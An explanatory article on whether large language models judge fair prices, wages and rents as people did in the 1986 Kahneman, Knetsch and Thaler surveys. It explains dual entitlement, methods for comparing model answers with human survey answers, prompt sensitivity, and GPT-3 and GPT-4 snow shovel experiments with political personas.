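# Do language models judge fair prices, fair wages and ownership as people do?

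## The original surveys and the idea of entitlement

Psychologists and economists who study what people think is fair in the marketplace often use vignettes, short stories about an action that respondents judge. In one of the best known, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a big snowstorm. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) put this story to 107 Canadians by telephone, and 82 percent called the increase unfair.

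Researchers now give the same story to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to continue text by training on huge collections of it. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4. Other researchers have used stories about pay and disputed property. A model that answers "unfair" agrees with most of the Canadians surveyed. It may have learned the rule behind their answer, the story and its result may be in its training text, or it may call any price rise in bad weather unfair. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the rule is.

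### The telephone surveys

Kahneman, a psychologist, and Knetsch and Thaler, both economists, began with the puzzle of why shops and employers often pass up a profit that the market seems to offer them. Shops sell out of popular items when they could charge more, and employers seldom cut pay when unemployment rises. Some economists, including Arthur Okun, had suggested that customers and workers would resent price rises and pay cuts in these situations as unfair. Kahneman and colleagues set out to find out which moves people resent.

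The interviews ran from May 1984 to July 1985. Interviewers phoned randomly selected adults in the Toronto and Vancouver areas in the evening and spoke to equal numbers of women and men. Each interview lasted about ten minutes and included at most five questions on fairness. After each story, the respondent rated the firm's action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The researchers combined the first two answers into "acceptable" and the last two into "unfair", and reported the share of each.

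Merging the answers hides how strongly people approved or objected. A companion paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), gives the full response distribution, meaning the share of respondents who chose each of the four answers, for two of the stories. It words the third answer "somewhat unfair". In one story, a photocopying shop cuts its employee's wage because other workers can now be hired for less. Of respondents, 4 percent called the cut completely fair, 13 percent acceptable, 34 percent somewhat unfair and 49 percent very unfair. In the other, a landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs, and the corresponding shares were 39, 36, 18 and 7 percent. Most people who objected to the wage cut therefore thought it very unfair, and about half of those who accepted the rent increase thought it completely fair. For the other stories, the two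 papers give only the merged figures, which limits how precisely a model's answers can be compared with people's.

No respondent heard two contrasting versions of the same story, because of what Kahneman and colleagues had found in an earlier round of interviews, described in the companion paper. Respondents there considered a seller whose cost per table had fallen by $20, once through cheaper materials and once through a more efficient way of working. Their answers to whichever case came first gave no support to the idea that a seller may keep more of a saving earned by efficiency. But among the minority who answered the two cases differently, 62 percent supported it, naming a lower fair price after the saving on materials. Kahneman and colleagues called principles that appear only when people compare cases weak, and likened them to the choice between a week in Paris and a week in Paris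 plus one dollar. Everyone prefers the second offer, but people who saw only one of the two would value either the same. The researchers wanted the strong rules, which show up without a comparison, so they gave each version to different people. The same caution applies to a language model, since a model given both versions in one prompt can make a comparison that no Canadian respondent could.

Roughly 100 to 200 people heard each version. With 100 respondents, chance alone can move a percentage by up to ten points in either direction, so the human figures are estimates. The researchers claimed no moral authority for these figures and used "it is fair" as shorthand for "a substantial majority of the population studied thinks it fair".

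### Dual entitlement

Kahneman and colleagues start their explanation of the answers from the reference transaction, the past price, wage or rent that people treat as the baseline for judging a change. If a firm and a customer have dealt with each other before, people use their most recent terms as the baseline, unless both sides knew those terms were temporary. If the two have no such history, people use the going market rate.

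In a reference transaction, the customer pays a certain price, and the profit the firm makes at that price is its reference profit. Dual entitlement is the principle that customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and the firm is entitled to its reference profit.

A little arithmetic makes the rule exact. Suppose a firm has been charging a price *p*₀ for something that costs it *c*₀, so that its reference profit is *p*₀ − *c*₀. Its cost then moves to *c*₁ and it charges *p*₁. Measured from the baseline,

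- the customer's outcome is *p*₀ − *p*₁;
- the firm's outcome is (*p*₁ − *c*₁) − (*p*₀ − *c*₀).

Any price rise is a loss to the customer. People accept that loss when the increase does no more than recover a higher cost, so the firm gains nothing. They condemn it when the firm gains at the customer's expense. In the shovel story, the customer loses $5 and the store gains $5. If the wholesale price of shovels had also risen by $5, customers would still have paid $20, but the store would have gained nothing.

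When the two claims conflict, the firm's takes priority. A firm whose usual profit is threatened may pass on the whole loss, but only if the loss arises from the transaction in question. A landlord may not raise the rent to make up for income lost elsewhere, and 79 percent of 147 respondents thought it unfair for a grocer to raise the price of peanut butter already in stock after hearing that the wholesale price had gone up.

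### Prices and rents

The shovel case contrasts with one in which a transport mix-up leaves an area short of lettuce. The grocer pays 30 cents a head more than usual and raises the shelf price by the same amount, so the profit per head does not change. Of 101 respondents, 79 percent found the increase acceptable.

Both stories contain a shortage and a price rise, but they also differ in hardship, since a blizzard is an emergency and a lack of lettuce is a nuisance. That difference has nothing to do with entitlement, so the two stories together do not prove the rule. In another of the 1986 stories, a grocer receives the only Red Delicious apples in town at the regular wholesale cost and charges 25 percent extra for them. Other apples are plentiful and nobody suffers any hardship, yet 63 percent of 102 respondents objected. Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat (2020), in *Pricing under Fairness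 Concerns*, cite a later survey of 72 Florida students in which most objected to a price rise even without hardship. Hardship raised the share who objected from 69 percent, after an ordinary increase in demand, to 86 percent.

Kahneman and colleagues observed that these norms of fairness are not norms of charity, and two of their questions about landlords show the difference between entitlement and sympathy. In one, a landlord whose costs have risen substantially raises the rent to cover them, although the tenant is on a fixed income and will have to move. Of 151 respondents, 75 percent found this acceptable. In the other, a landlord learns that the tenant has taken a job close to the house and is therefore unlikely to leave, and raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. Of 157 respondents, 91 percent called this unfair. Someone who judged by the harm to the tenant would rank the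 two cases the other way round, because losing a home is worse than losing $40 a month.

### Wages

The clearest evidence comes from pairs of stories in which the money is the same or nearly so and only the entitlements differ. In the photocopying story, an employee who has worked at a shop for six months earns $9 an hour. A nearby factory closes, unemployment rises, and other small shops begin to hire reliable people for similar work at $7. If the owner cuts the employee's pay to $7, 83 percent of 98 respondents call it unfair. If the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, only 27 percent of 125 do. The shop pays $7 an hour for the same job in both versions, but the replacement loses no pay and has no claim to the previous employee's wage.

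In a third version, a house painter who pays two assistants $9 an hour switches to landscaping, where the going wage is lower, and cuts their pay to $7. They lose as much as the photocopying employee does, but 63 percent of 94 respondents found the cut acceptable. Respondents evidently saw the new trade as a new transaction with its own market rate. This result rules out the simpler idea that people object whenever an individual's pay goes down.

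Another pair of questions varies inflation. In the first, a company making a small profit, in a town with high unemployment and no inflation, cuts wages by 7 percent, and 62 percent of 125 respondents called this unfair. In the second, inflation is 12 percent and the company raises wages by 5 percent, and only 22 percent of 129 respondents called this unfair. Workers lose nearly the same buying power in both cases, 7 percent in the first and a little over 6 percent in the second (1.05 divided by 1.12 is about 0.94). Yet respondents counted the cut as a loss from the baseline wage and the raise as a gain. Economists call this habit of thinking in dollars and ignoring what they buy money illusion.

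Kahneman and colleagues used the same method on three further situations.

| Situation | One version | Unfair | Other version | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular car is in short supply | Dealer who sold at list price now charges $200 above it | 71% of 130 | Dealer who sold at $200 below list price now charges list price | 42% of 123 |
| A small company's business has stopped growing | Owners cut wages by 10% | 61% of 100 | Owners drop a customary 10% bonus | 20% of 98 |
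| Unemployment is severe and cheaper workers are available | Company that is making money cuts wages by 5% | 77% of 195 | Company that is losing money cuts wages by 5% | 32% of 195 |

In the last pair, the workers lose the same 5 percent in both versions, but the firm is either adding to a healthy profit or defending a threatened one. In the other two pairs, the judgment depends on what people take as the baseline. People accept the loss of a bonus more readily than a wage cut because they regard a bonus as an extra, even when it has been paid every year. The car dealer's customers pay $200 more than before in either version, but when the dealer has been giving a discount, respondents can take either the discounted price or the list price as the baseline. Those who start from the discounted price see a loss, while those who start from the list price see only the end of a favor, so opinion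 on that version split 58 to 42. Kahneman and colleagues expected disagreement in such cases, where people share the principle but differ over which precedent it applies to.

### When costs fall

If a firm's costs fall and its price doesn't change, the firm gains, but the customer pays the same as before and loses nothing. The firm may keep the saving under the dual-entitlement account, but would have to lower its price under a stricter rule that defines a fair price as cost plus a normal markup.

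Kahneman and colleagues had expected most people to apply the stricter cost-plus rule, but reported in the companion paper that they were wrong. Their 975 respondents considered a seller of $150 tables whose costs had fallen by $20. Even in the cases most favorable to the rule, where a shop or a wholesaler was buying more cheaply, only about a third named a fair price of $130 or less, and about half said that fairness required no price cut.

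The later surveys tested this again with a factory that sells its tables at $200. When the cost of a table fell by $20 and the factory left its price alone, 47 percent of 100 respondents called this unfair. When the cost fell by $40 and the factory cut the price by $20, only 21 percent of 102 did. The factory makes an extra $20 a table in both versions, so its gain cannot explain the difference. Respondents liked to see the saving shared, though they were split on whether the factory owed its customers a share.

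This is the least secure part of the account. A 53 to 47 split among 100 people is statistically a tie. It fits a rule that imposes no clear duty to share, but it would also fit a population in which half follow dual entitlement and half follow cost-plus. Eyster and colleagues summarize some later surveys that found people do expect lower prices when costs fall.

### Baselines that move

Across these stories, respondents judged changes from a starting point. The parties' final position did not determine the judgment by itself, as the two photocopying workers paid $7 show, and the size of the gain can matter surprisingly little. When a grocery chain charged 5 percent more in the one town where it had no competitor, 76 percent of 101 respondents called it unfair, and the answers did not differ significantly for markups of 10 or 15 percent. Outcomes still count, but people first classify them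 as gains or losses for each side relative to the starting point.

People treat terms as a baseline because they are used to them. Kahneman and colleagues stressed that this baseline, the reference transaction, is normal but "not necessarily" just, and that terms which seem unfair at first may in time become the new reference. For example, charging above list price for a popular car could cause outrage at first, then spread slowly from dealer to dealer until it became ordinary practice. They therefore thought that what people consider fair and what they expect firms to do should be similar. Their own figures support this only in part. In one scenario, a gardener, Mr. Green, learns that he could replace his two $7 workers with equally good ones at $6. When his business was doing poorly, 67 percent of respondents mentioned replacing the workers or bargaining them down as fair, and 75 percent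 of those who had to guess thought he would try to reduce his labor costs. When it was doing well, the figures were 25 and 49 percent. Approval and expectation moved in the same direction, but they differed by 24 points when business was good.

Each respondent to the telephone surveys answered only once, so the surveys could not show a baseline shifting. Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, produced such a shift in three laboratory experiments with 444 participants. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. In the basic experiment, participants first played 15 rounds of a market version. For some, two proposers competed to have one responder accept their offer, which drove offers up. For others, two responders competed for one proposer's offer, and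 the proposer kept most of the money. Then everyone played 15 rounds one against one, and each responder stated the lowest offer they would accept.

In the first of those rounds, responders from the generous market demanded on average 36 percent more than responders from the stingy one, although the two groups were playing the same game and differed only in their past experience. About half of the gap remained 15 rounds later. Herz and Taubinsky compared this experiment with the other two, in which some players changed roles or saw the results of both markets. They attributed between half and three-quarters of the effect to the offers people had observed and the rest to what they had earned themselves. Dividing chips in a laboratory differs from buying a shovel, but the experiment isolates the cause in a way that a survey cannot. It also gives a reason to treat the Canadian percentages as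 the view of particular people at a particular time. Surveys in other countries and decades have since examined this question.

### What to ask of a language model

A language model has never bought anything or earned a wage, so any baseline its answers follow must come from the story in the prompt or from what people have written about similar cases.

One matching answer cannot show whether a model tracks the baseline. A model could also call the snow shovel price rise unfair by following a cruder rule, such as that price rises are unfair, that firms should not profit in emergencies, or that the poorer party should win. In other stories, these rules give different answers from dual entitlement. A model that goes by sympathy will side with the tenant on a fixed income, whereas three-quarters of the Canadians sided with the landlord. A model that objects to low pay as such will give the same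 answer for the photocopying shop's old employee and its new one. The useful evidence is therefore how a model's answer changes between two versions of a story.

Models may match the Canadian respondents through memorization, which means producing an answer because the study or its result was in the training text. Horton and colleagues raise this worry. The shovel story has been in print for forty years, and it very probably appears many times in the models' training text. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2017), which explains Thaler's prize, reproduces it with the 82 percent figure. A memorized match would look like understanding, and it would be less useful because similarity on a scenario from the training data is a poor guide to similarity on related scenarios, as *This human study did not involve human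 subjects* (2026) points out.

A model that gives the same answer every time can agree with the majority on every story and still misrepresent the population. Among the Canadians surveyed, 18 percent had no objection to the $20 shovel, and opinion on the table maker's saving was split almost evenly. Horton and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a socialist, a libertarian or a person with some other political outlook, and asked it about each combination of outlook and price increase 100 times. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same. Real socialists and libertarians presumably differ more than that among themselves, but the published results of the 1986 surveys don't break the answers down by politics, so they can't be used to measure how much more.

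## How a vignette is put to a model and compared with human answers

A researcher tests a language model on one of the 1986 vignettes by typing the story and the possible answers into a prompt, the text the model continues. The researcher usually adds an instruction, such as to reply with a single number. Horton and colleagues did this with the snow shovel vignette, keeping it almost word for word and numbering the answers from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair).

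### From probabilities to an answer

A model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt calls for a number from 1 to 4, most of the probability should fall on those four tokens. Software then picks one token, and a setting called temperature controls how. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked.

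More exactly, the model gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and at temperature *T* the probability of picking it is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose a hypothetical model at temperature 1 answers "unfair" with a probability of 90 percent and "acceptable" with 10 percent, which is odds of 9 to 1. At temperature 2 the odds fall to their square root, 3 to 1, and 75 percent of runs give "unfair". At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, to 81 to 1, and at 0 every run gives "unfair". The share of "unfair" answers to the price rise therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chose, and no temperature corresponds to the population of Toronto. Some models don't let the researcher choose. When a model rejected a temperature setting, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) left the setting out and accepted the provider's default.

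### Why 100 runs are not 100 people

A model's answer to the same prompt can vary by chance, so researchers usually run the prompt many times and count the answers. These counts estimate one model's probabilities for one prompt, whereas a survey samples many people with different histories and opinions. More runs only make the estimate of those probabilities more precise. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that treating 1,000 outputs as 1,000 participants produces confidence intervals that are far too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan their samples around independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of runs.

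Repeated runs of the same prompt may hardly vary. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was partly following the instruction. They also gave it American opinion questions with descriptions of respondents, and repeated each combination 50 times. In 57 percent of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same.

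Raising the temperature would not have solved this. In some tests, the scores of the top two answers differed by more than 14. By the formula above, a gap of 14 would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70–30 split, and the highest setting available was 2. Jang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They could compare versions from before and after that training in three model families. In all three, the assistant strayed further from the requested percentages, although the earlier versions were unreliable too.

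To get more varied answers, researchers use several models or add persona prompts, which tell the model what kind of person to answer as. Horton and colleagues described each political outlook in a single sentence, while Chen and colleagues listed traits including age, sex, race, education and politics. Such personas may or may not reproduce the disagreement found among real people. In *Who Owns That?*, a study of ownership disputes, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 24 model configurations only five times each, because answers generally varied more between configurations than between repeated runs of the same one. However, the models were trained on much the same text, so they can't be counted as 24 independent respondents.

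Xiao and colleagues also presented every story in a fresh conversation, so that no model could compare one story with another.

### Four standards of match

A claim that a model judges as people do can refer to any of four results, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strictest:

1. Same majority: the model's most common answer is the one most people gave.
2. Same direction: between two versions of a story, the model's answers move the same way as people's.
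3. Same distribution: each answer has the same share among the model's runs as among the people surveyed.
4. Same change: when the story changes who is entitled to what, the model's distribution shifts by as much as the human one.

Checking for the same distribution requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A common one is total variation distance. If *h*ᵢ is the share of people who gave answer *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the share of model runs that gave it, then

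distance = ½ Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ|.

Suppose 82 percent of people answer "unfair" and 18 percent "acceptable", while a model's output is always "unfair". The majority answer is the same, but the distance is ½ × (0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18. When a model's answer never varies, the distance is the share of people who gave a different answer.

The measured distance between a model's answers and people's depends on how finely the researcher divides the response scale. In the photocopying vignette, 83 percent of Canadians objected to the wage cut, so a model that always objects is at a distance of 0.17 when the answers are grouped into fair and unfair. On the full four-point scale, only 34 percent chose "somewhat unfair", so a model that always gives that answer is at a distance of 0.66.

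Small distances can also arise by chance, since the human figures are estimates. On the shovel question, a distance of 0.18 from the published figure is evidence of a real difference, but 0.05 is not. Xiao and colleagues offer another comparison, the average difference between two people's answers. They can apply the distance formula to single answers because each of their respondents divided 100 points among the people claiming an object.

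For the same change, the calculation is a subtraction:

difference in changes = (model after − model before) − (human after − human before).

"Before" and "after" are the two versions of the story, and zero means the model's answers shifted exactly as people's did. The next table applies both measures to the shovel and lettuce stories. The human figures are from 1986, and the three models are invented for illustration.

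| | Shovels: unfair | Lettuce: unfair | Change | Distance, shovels | Distance, lettuce | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadians | 82% | 21% | −61 points | – | – | – |
| Illustrative model A | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.79 | +61 points |
| Illustrative model B | 100% | 39% | −61 points | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Illustrative model C | 82% | 60% | −22 points | 0 | 0.39 | +39 points |

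Model A calls every price rise unfair. It agrees with the majority on the shovel story, so it would pass a test that used only that story. On the lettuce story it disagrees with four-fifths of the respondents, and the grocer's higher costs make no difference to its answers. Model C matches the human percentages for the shovel story exactly, which could mean it memorized them. From the shovel story to the lettuce story, its answers shift in the same direction as people's, but only about a third as far.

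The ranking is only rough because a model can change its answers as much as people do without matching the human distributions. Model B's answers shift exactly as much as people's do between the two stories, but they don't match the human distribution on either one. A model that matched both distributions would necessarily match the change too. The change matters more for the question of entitlement.

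The shovel and lettuce stories are convenient for showing the arithmetic, but they also differ in hardship. The photocopying pair is a cleaner test, and the share of people who object falls by 56 percentage points from one story to the other.

Real studies have also found that models can meet one of these standards but not another. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the results of an unpublished 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. The models were unlikely to have seen these results in training. They reproduced the pattern across experimental conditions reasonably well, but not the spread of answers. On the number of packs bought, no model came closer to the human distributions than a simple baseline that used the pooled human answers for every condition. Some models with accurate averages did worse than that baseline.

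Research on people has examples of the opposite case, in which the levels are wrong but the effect is informative. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that volunteers who don't resemble the general population often show treatment effects (differences between the versions of an experiment) similar to those in the general population. A model could be useful in the same way, but researchers would have to show this with human data from both versions.

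### Verdict, role or estimate

The wording of the request determines which kind of answer these measures are applied to. A researcher can ask a model for its own verdict on the $20 shovel, ask it to answer as a particular person, such as a retired teacher in Vancouver, or ask it to estimate what percentage of Canadians would call the price unfair. These answers may differ. An economist may think the price rise is acceptable and still correctly predict that most people will object, and a model can give the same combination of answers.

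A model's estimate of the percentages is usually closer to survey results than its pooled individual answers are. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 American opinion questions as 100 different people and pooled the replies, which had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey. When they asked once for the percentages, with no personas, the distance was 0.22. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same advantage for most general-purpose models, but models specially trained on data from behavioral experiments tended to do better when they answered as individuals.

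With the 1986 stories, however, the model may have memorized the published figure, so a good estimate is weak evidence that it applies a rule of fairness. Its own verdicts on paired vignettes bear more directly on whether it responds to entitlements, though its answers to a given vignette may not vary, leaving no spread to compare with a population's. Chen and colleagues combined a role with an estimate by describing a person and asking for the probability that this person would choose each answer.

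### Details that change the answer

Any of these procedures can give a different result after a change that leaves the story intact. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with the temperature set to 0 to remove chance variation. They then reversed the order of the answer options, or had the model reply with the full text of an answer instead of just its number. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the typical variation between countries in the human data, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

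In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had the models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the models' preference on three of six value dimensions. Switching the model's assigned role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach also significantly changed it on three. These results are less damaging than the layout results, since an applicant and a manager could reasonably look for different things in a letter. People's answers also depend on how a scale is designed, and the comparison with countries doesn't measure how much the same changes would affect people's answers.

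Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found such a ranking when they made the model take a side on a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral fifth option, it chose neutral in every comparison. The 1986 fairness scale also has four points and no neutral option. Keeping that scale makes the model's answers comparable with the Canadians', but a model's "unfair" may then reflect only a slight lean toward that answer.

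Newer models are less sensitive to answer order, but it still affects them. When Chen and colleagues reversed the answer order on an American social survey, about 10 percent of the answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed, compared with 1 to 3 percent when the original prompt was repeated. On questions about values from a survey of 63 countries, reversal changed 14 percent of Sonnet's answers and 23 percent of Haiku's. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models and measured how often each gave its most common answer across variants of a question. For opinion questions, the average was 89 percent when they paraphrased the instructions and 33 percent when they reordered the answers. For factual questions, the average under reordering was 49 percent.

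The order of the answers could affect how a model judges the snow shovel vignette. Kahneman and colleagues listed them from completely fair to very unfair, and Horton and colleagues reversed the order. If a model tends to choose answers listed first, the reversed order makes it more likely to answer "unfair".

The labels and wording of the answer options can also affect a model's answers. Lin describes research by Oh and Demberg in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important". The two 1986 fairness papers differ on whether the third answer is "unfair" or "somewhat unfair", so a researcher should try both.

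Sometimes a model refuses to answer or replies in a form that the software can't read. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave unusable replies to 57 percent of the prompts based on the American survey. Among the usable replies, its top-rated answer matched the real respondent's 51 percent of the time. If unusable replies count as failures, the figure is 22 percent. Researchers can try to prevent refusals by telling a model to take a clear stance, but *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes from earlier work that this can change which answer the model picks.

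Researchers cannot see some other influences on a model's answers. Chat services often place default instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and companies update models without announcing it. Lin lists both as possible causes of a difference that a researcher might attribute to the story.

A model may also fill in facts that the story leaves out. Horton and colleagues had 43 models choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 when the prompt gave no typical wage for the job, and by $1.98 when it gave one of $12. The researchers think the results differed because the models, when given no typical wage, inferred one from what the applicants were asking for. They think human employers would probably do the same. In a fairness vignette, the typical wage can serve as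 the reference transaction, so a model may assume its own if the vignette leaves it out.

A researcher could try prompts until one gives the answer they want, which Horton and colleagues call prompt hacking. They recommend publishing the code and repeating each experiment with many variants of the prompt. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can create variants automatically by reversing the order of the answer options, changing their labels or removing the "don't know" option.

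Paired vignettes also offer some protection against layout effects. If a layout adds ten points to the share of "unfair" answers in both versions of a story, the ten points cancel when the researcher subtracts one share from the other. They don't cancel if the model already answers "unfair" every time in one version, so that the share can't rise, or if the layout affects the two versions differently. Running both versions with the answers in both orders would reveal either problem.

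## Price rises after a shortage

Horton first ran the snow shovel experiment on GPT-3 in a sole-authored 2023 paper. Horton and colleagues rebuilt it on GPT-4 for the February 2026 revision. Both versions vary the store's new price and the politics of the respondent the model plays.

### GPT-3 in 2023

The 2023 experiment used text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable GPT-3 models. The store raised its price from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100, and the prompt gave the respondent a political outlook ranging from socialist to libertarian. Horton also varied the wording, so that the store "raises" the price in some prompts, as in the 1986 story, and "changes" it in others.

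The only effect of wording Horton found was that "raises" moved the socialist persona from "unfair" to "very unfair" on the $20 shovel. The size of the increase mattered more. The moderate and libertarian personas called $16 and $20 acceptable, but every persona called $40 unfair, and at $100 even the liberal persona switched to "very unfair". The conservative persona, however, called all four prices unfair, so it was stricter than the moderate. Horton couldn't tell whether this came from the vagueness of the word "conservative" or whether real conservatives would judge the same way, and suggested that researchers might explore the contrast with libertarians.

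In the 1986 survey, 82 percent of people objected to the $20 price. Horton roughly estimated that at most 63 percent of Americans would object if all moderates accepted it, as the moderate persona did, since about 37 percent of Americans described themselves as moderate in 2021. Horton suggested that inflation had made a $20 shovel less shocking, and noted that the top-listed snow shovel on Amazon cost $37.61 in December 2022. Yet every persona called $40 unfair, although it is close to that real price. The model seems to have judged prices against the story's original $15 more than against the going price of shovels. Dual entitlement predicts this, but a simple dislike of large price increases would also produce it.

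### GPT-4 in 2026

For the revision, Horton and colleagues used GPT-4 at temperature 1. Each prompt began with a sentence such as "You are a socialist", which gave the model one of six personas: socialist, leftist, liberal, moderate, conservative or libertarian. They ran each persona with each of four prices 100 times, for a total of 2,400 answers.

The left-leaning personas called the original increase to $20 unfair or very unfair every time. The conservative and libertarian personas were more tolerant, although there were a few conservative objections to the $100 price. The researchers also scored the answers from 1 to 4 and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the score from the persona and the price. Its coefficients give the average score for each persona across the four prices.

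| Persona | Average score (1 = very unfair, 4 = completely fair) |
|---|---|
| Socialist | 1.25 |
| Leftist | 1.30 |
| Liberal | 1.95 |
| Moderate | 2.69 |
| Conservative | 2.99 |
| Libertarian | 3.55 |

The persona's politics alone accounted for 80 percent of the variation in scores, and the price increase alone for 4 percent. Each extra dollar lowered the score by about 0.006, so a price of $100 scored about half a point lower than a price of $16. Switching from the libertarian persona to the socialist one lowered the score by 2.3 points.

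Price may explain more than 4 percent of the variation, because the regression assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect. It would partly miss a sharp change between $20 and $40, for example. But politics explains 80 percent, so price and chance together account for only a fifth. The 80 percent figure depends on the choice of personas. A sixth of these simulated respondents were socialists and another sixth libertarians, and politics would probably explain less of the variation in a population with more moderates.

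In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times. For those prompts, the chance of any other answer is probably below 3 percent, since at 3 percent a run of 100 identical answers would happen only about one time in twenty. GPT-4 has clearly learned what these political labels imply about prices, though this is a modest achievement for "libertarian", which already describes an attitude to free markets. Every prompt also assigned a persona, so the experiment measures how GPT-4 plays six roles and not how it would judge the shovel's price without one.

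Some of the 2023 findings disappeared when the model changed. The conservative persona, which had rejected every price, now rated the increases acceptable on average. The libertarian persona had called $40 unfair, but its new average across the four prices was 3.55. Even if it called the two lower prices completely fair every time, its scores for $40 and $100 must together have averaged at least 3.1. The 2023 contrast between conservatives and libertarians had therefore largely gone by the next version. The change of model may not be the only cause, because the order of the answer options changed too.

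GPT-4 dates from 2023, and this is the only one of the five experiments in the 2026 revision that relies on it alone. A later model, GPT-4o, differed from it in another of the five, where models chose among four ways of splitting a safety budget between cars and highways and the prompt varied which split it presented as the existing one. Presenting a split as the existing one multiplied the odds of GPT-4 choosing it by about 2.5, but the odds of GPT-4o choosing it by only about 1.4. Both models therefore gave weight to a baseline stated in the prompt, although preferring an existing budget is different from thinking that someone is entitled to it. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, which compares several families of models, reports that answers to tasks about preferences become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced. Newer models might therefore come closer to people on the shovel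 story too, but this would have to be tested.

### The case for simulated respondents

Horton and colleagues recommend using models to explore hypotheses and try out experimental designs before paying for human respondents. They expect any finding from a model to need confirmation on people, and they don't offer these answers as a measure of public opinion. They say they "recapitulate" the earlier experiments and avoid the word "replicate".

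Their argument starts with the training text, which includes much of social science, with its theories and results, and an enormous amount of ordinary writing in which people bargain, complain about prices and explain what they bought. In one very old example, the prophet Amos denounces merchants who use false scales. Developers then train the models to follow instructions, so a researcher can assign a model a goal or an outlook and see what it does with it.

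They call the result *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational and usually self-interested person of economic theory. A theorist describes simplified people, works out how they would behave and then checks the prediction against data. Researchers can use simulated respondents in the same way, with the advantage that they can test any situation they can describe in words. For example, a researcher can add a sentence telling a language model that two players dividing money are friends, whereas an equation that doesn't include friendship would have to be extended and estimated again.

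Such a tool may also not need to be very accurate to be useful. Horton and colleagues cite research showing that trained social scientists are poor at predicting the results of experiments, so a model could help by predicting somewhat better than they do. It could also do harm by supporting a false idea or leading researchers to drop a true one.

This is a reasonable case for cheap exploration, but two of its supporting points fit poorly with the fairness experiment. Horton and colleagues argue that economists often don't need to worry much about whom they sample, because the patterns they study, such as people buying less when prices rise, hold for nearly everyone. But their own results on the shovel question depend mostly on who is answering. They also suggest that simulations based on simple social and demographic labels often do badly because the model produces caricatures. They prefer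 personas that state a principle, such as caring only about the total payoff, and mixtures of these brought the models closer to people in games about dividing money. "You are a socialist" falls somewhere between a label and a principle, because it implies an attitude to markets but leaves the model to infer what that means for a $20 shovel.

Comparisons with real people provide some evidence that models exaggerate how much politics affects views on prices. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, had it answer new questions as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. In their study of fees, the simulated respondents' fairness ratings matched people's on average but varied less. The simulations also exaggerated the link between being conservative and opposing price regulation.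 If a model exaggerates even when given hundreds of a person's answers, it could well produce a stronger stereotype from a one-sentence persona. The 2.3-point gap between the socialist and libertarian personas should therefore not be read as an estimate of the gap between real socialists and libertarians.

The researchers also have a stake in the method. Horton advises Anthropic, which develops language models, and all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot. The company's website hosts the code for their experiments and the guide to the software they recommend. The researchers publish their prompts and code, so anyone can rerun the shovel experiment on another model for a few dollars.

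### The size of a price rise and the reason for it

The 1986 surveys asked people about a $20 shovel but not a $16, $40 or $100 one, so three-quarters of GPT-4's answers have no human figure to compare with. The closest human evidence on the size of an increase comes from the grocery chain that charged more in a town without competitors, where people objected similarly to markups of 5, 10 and 15 percent. The shovel increases range from 7 to 567 percent, and people may well object more to the largest. But nobody has tested whether people's answers to the shovel story follow the same trend as GPT-4's.

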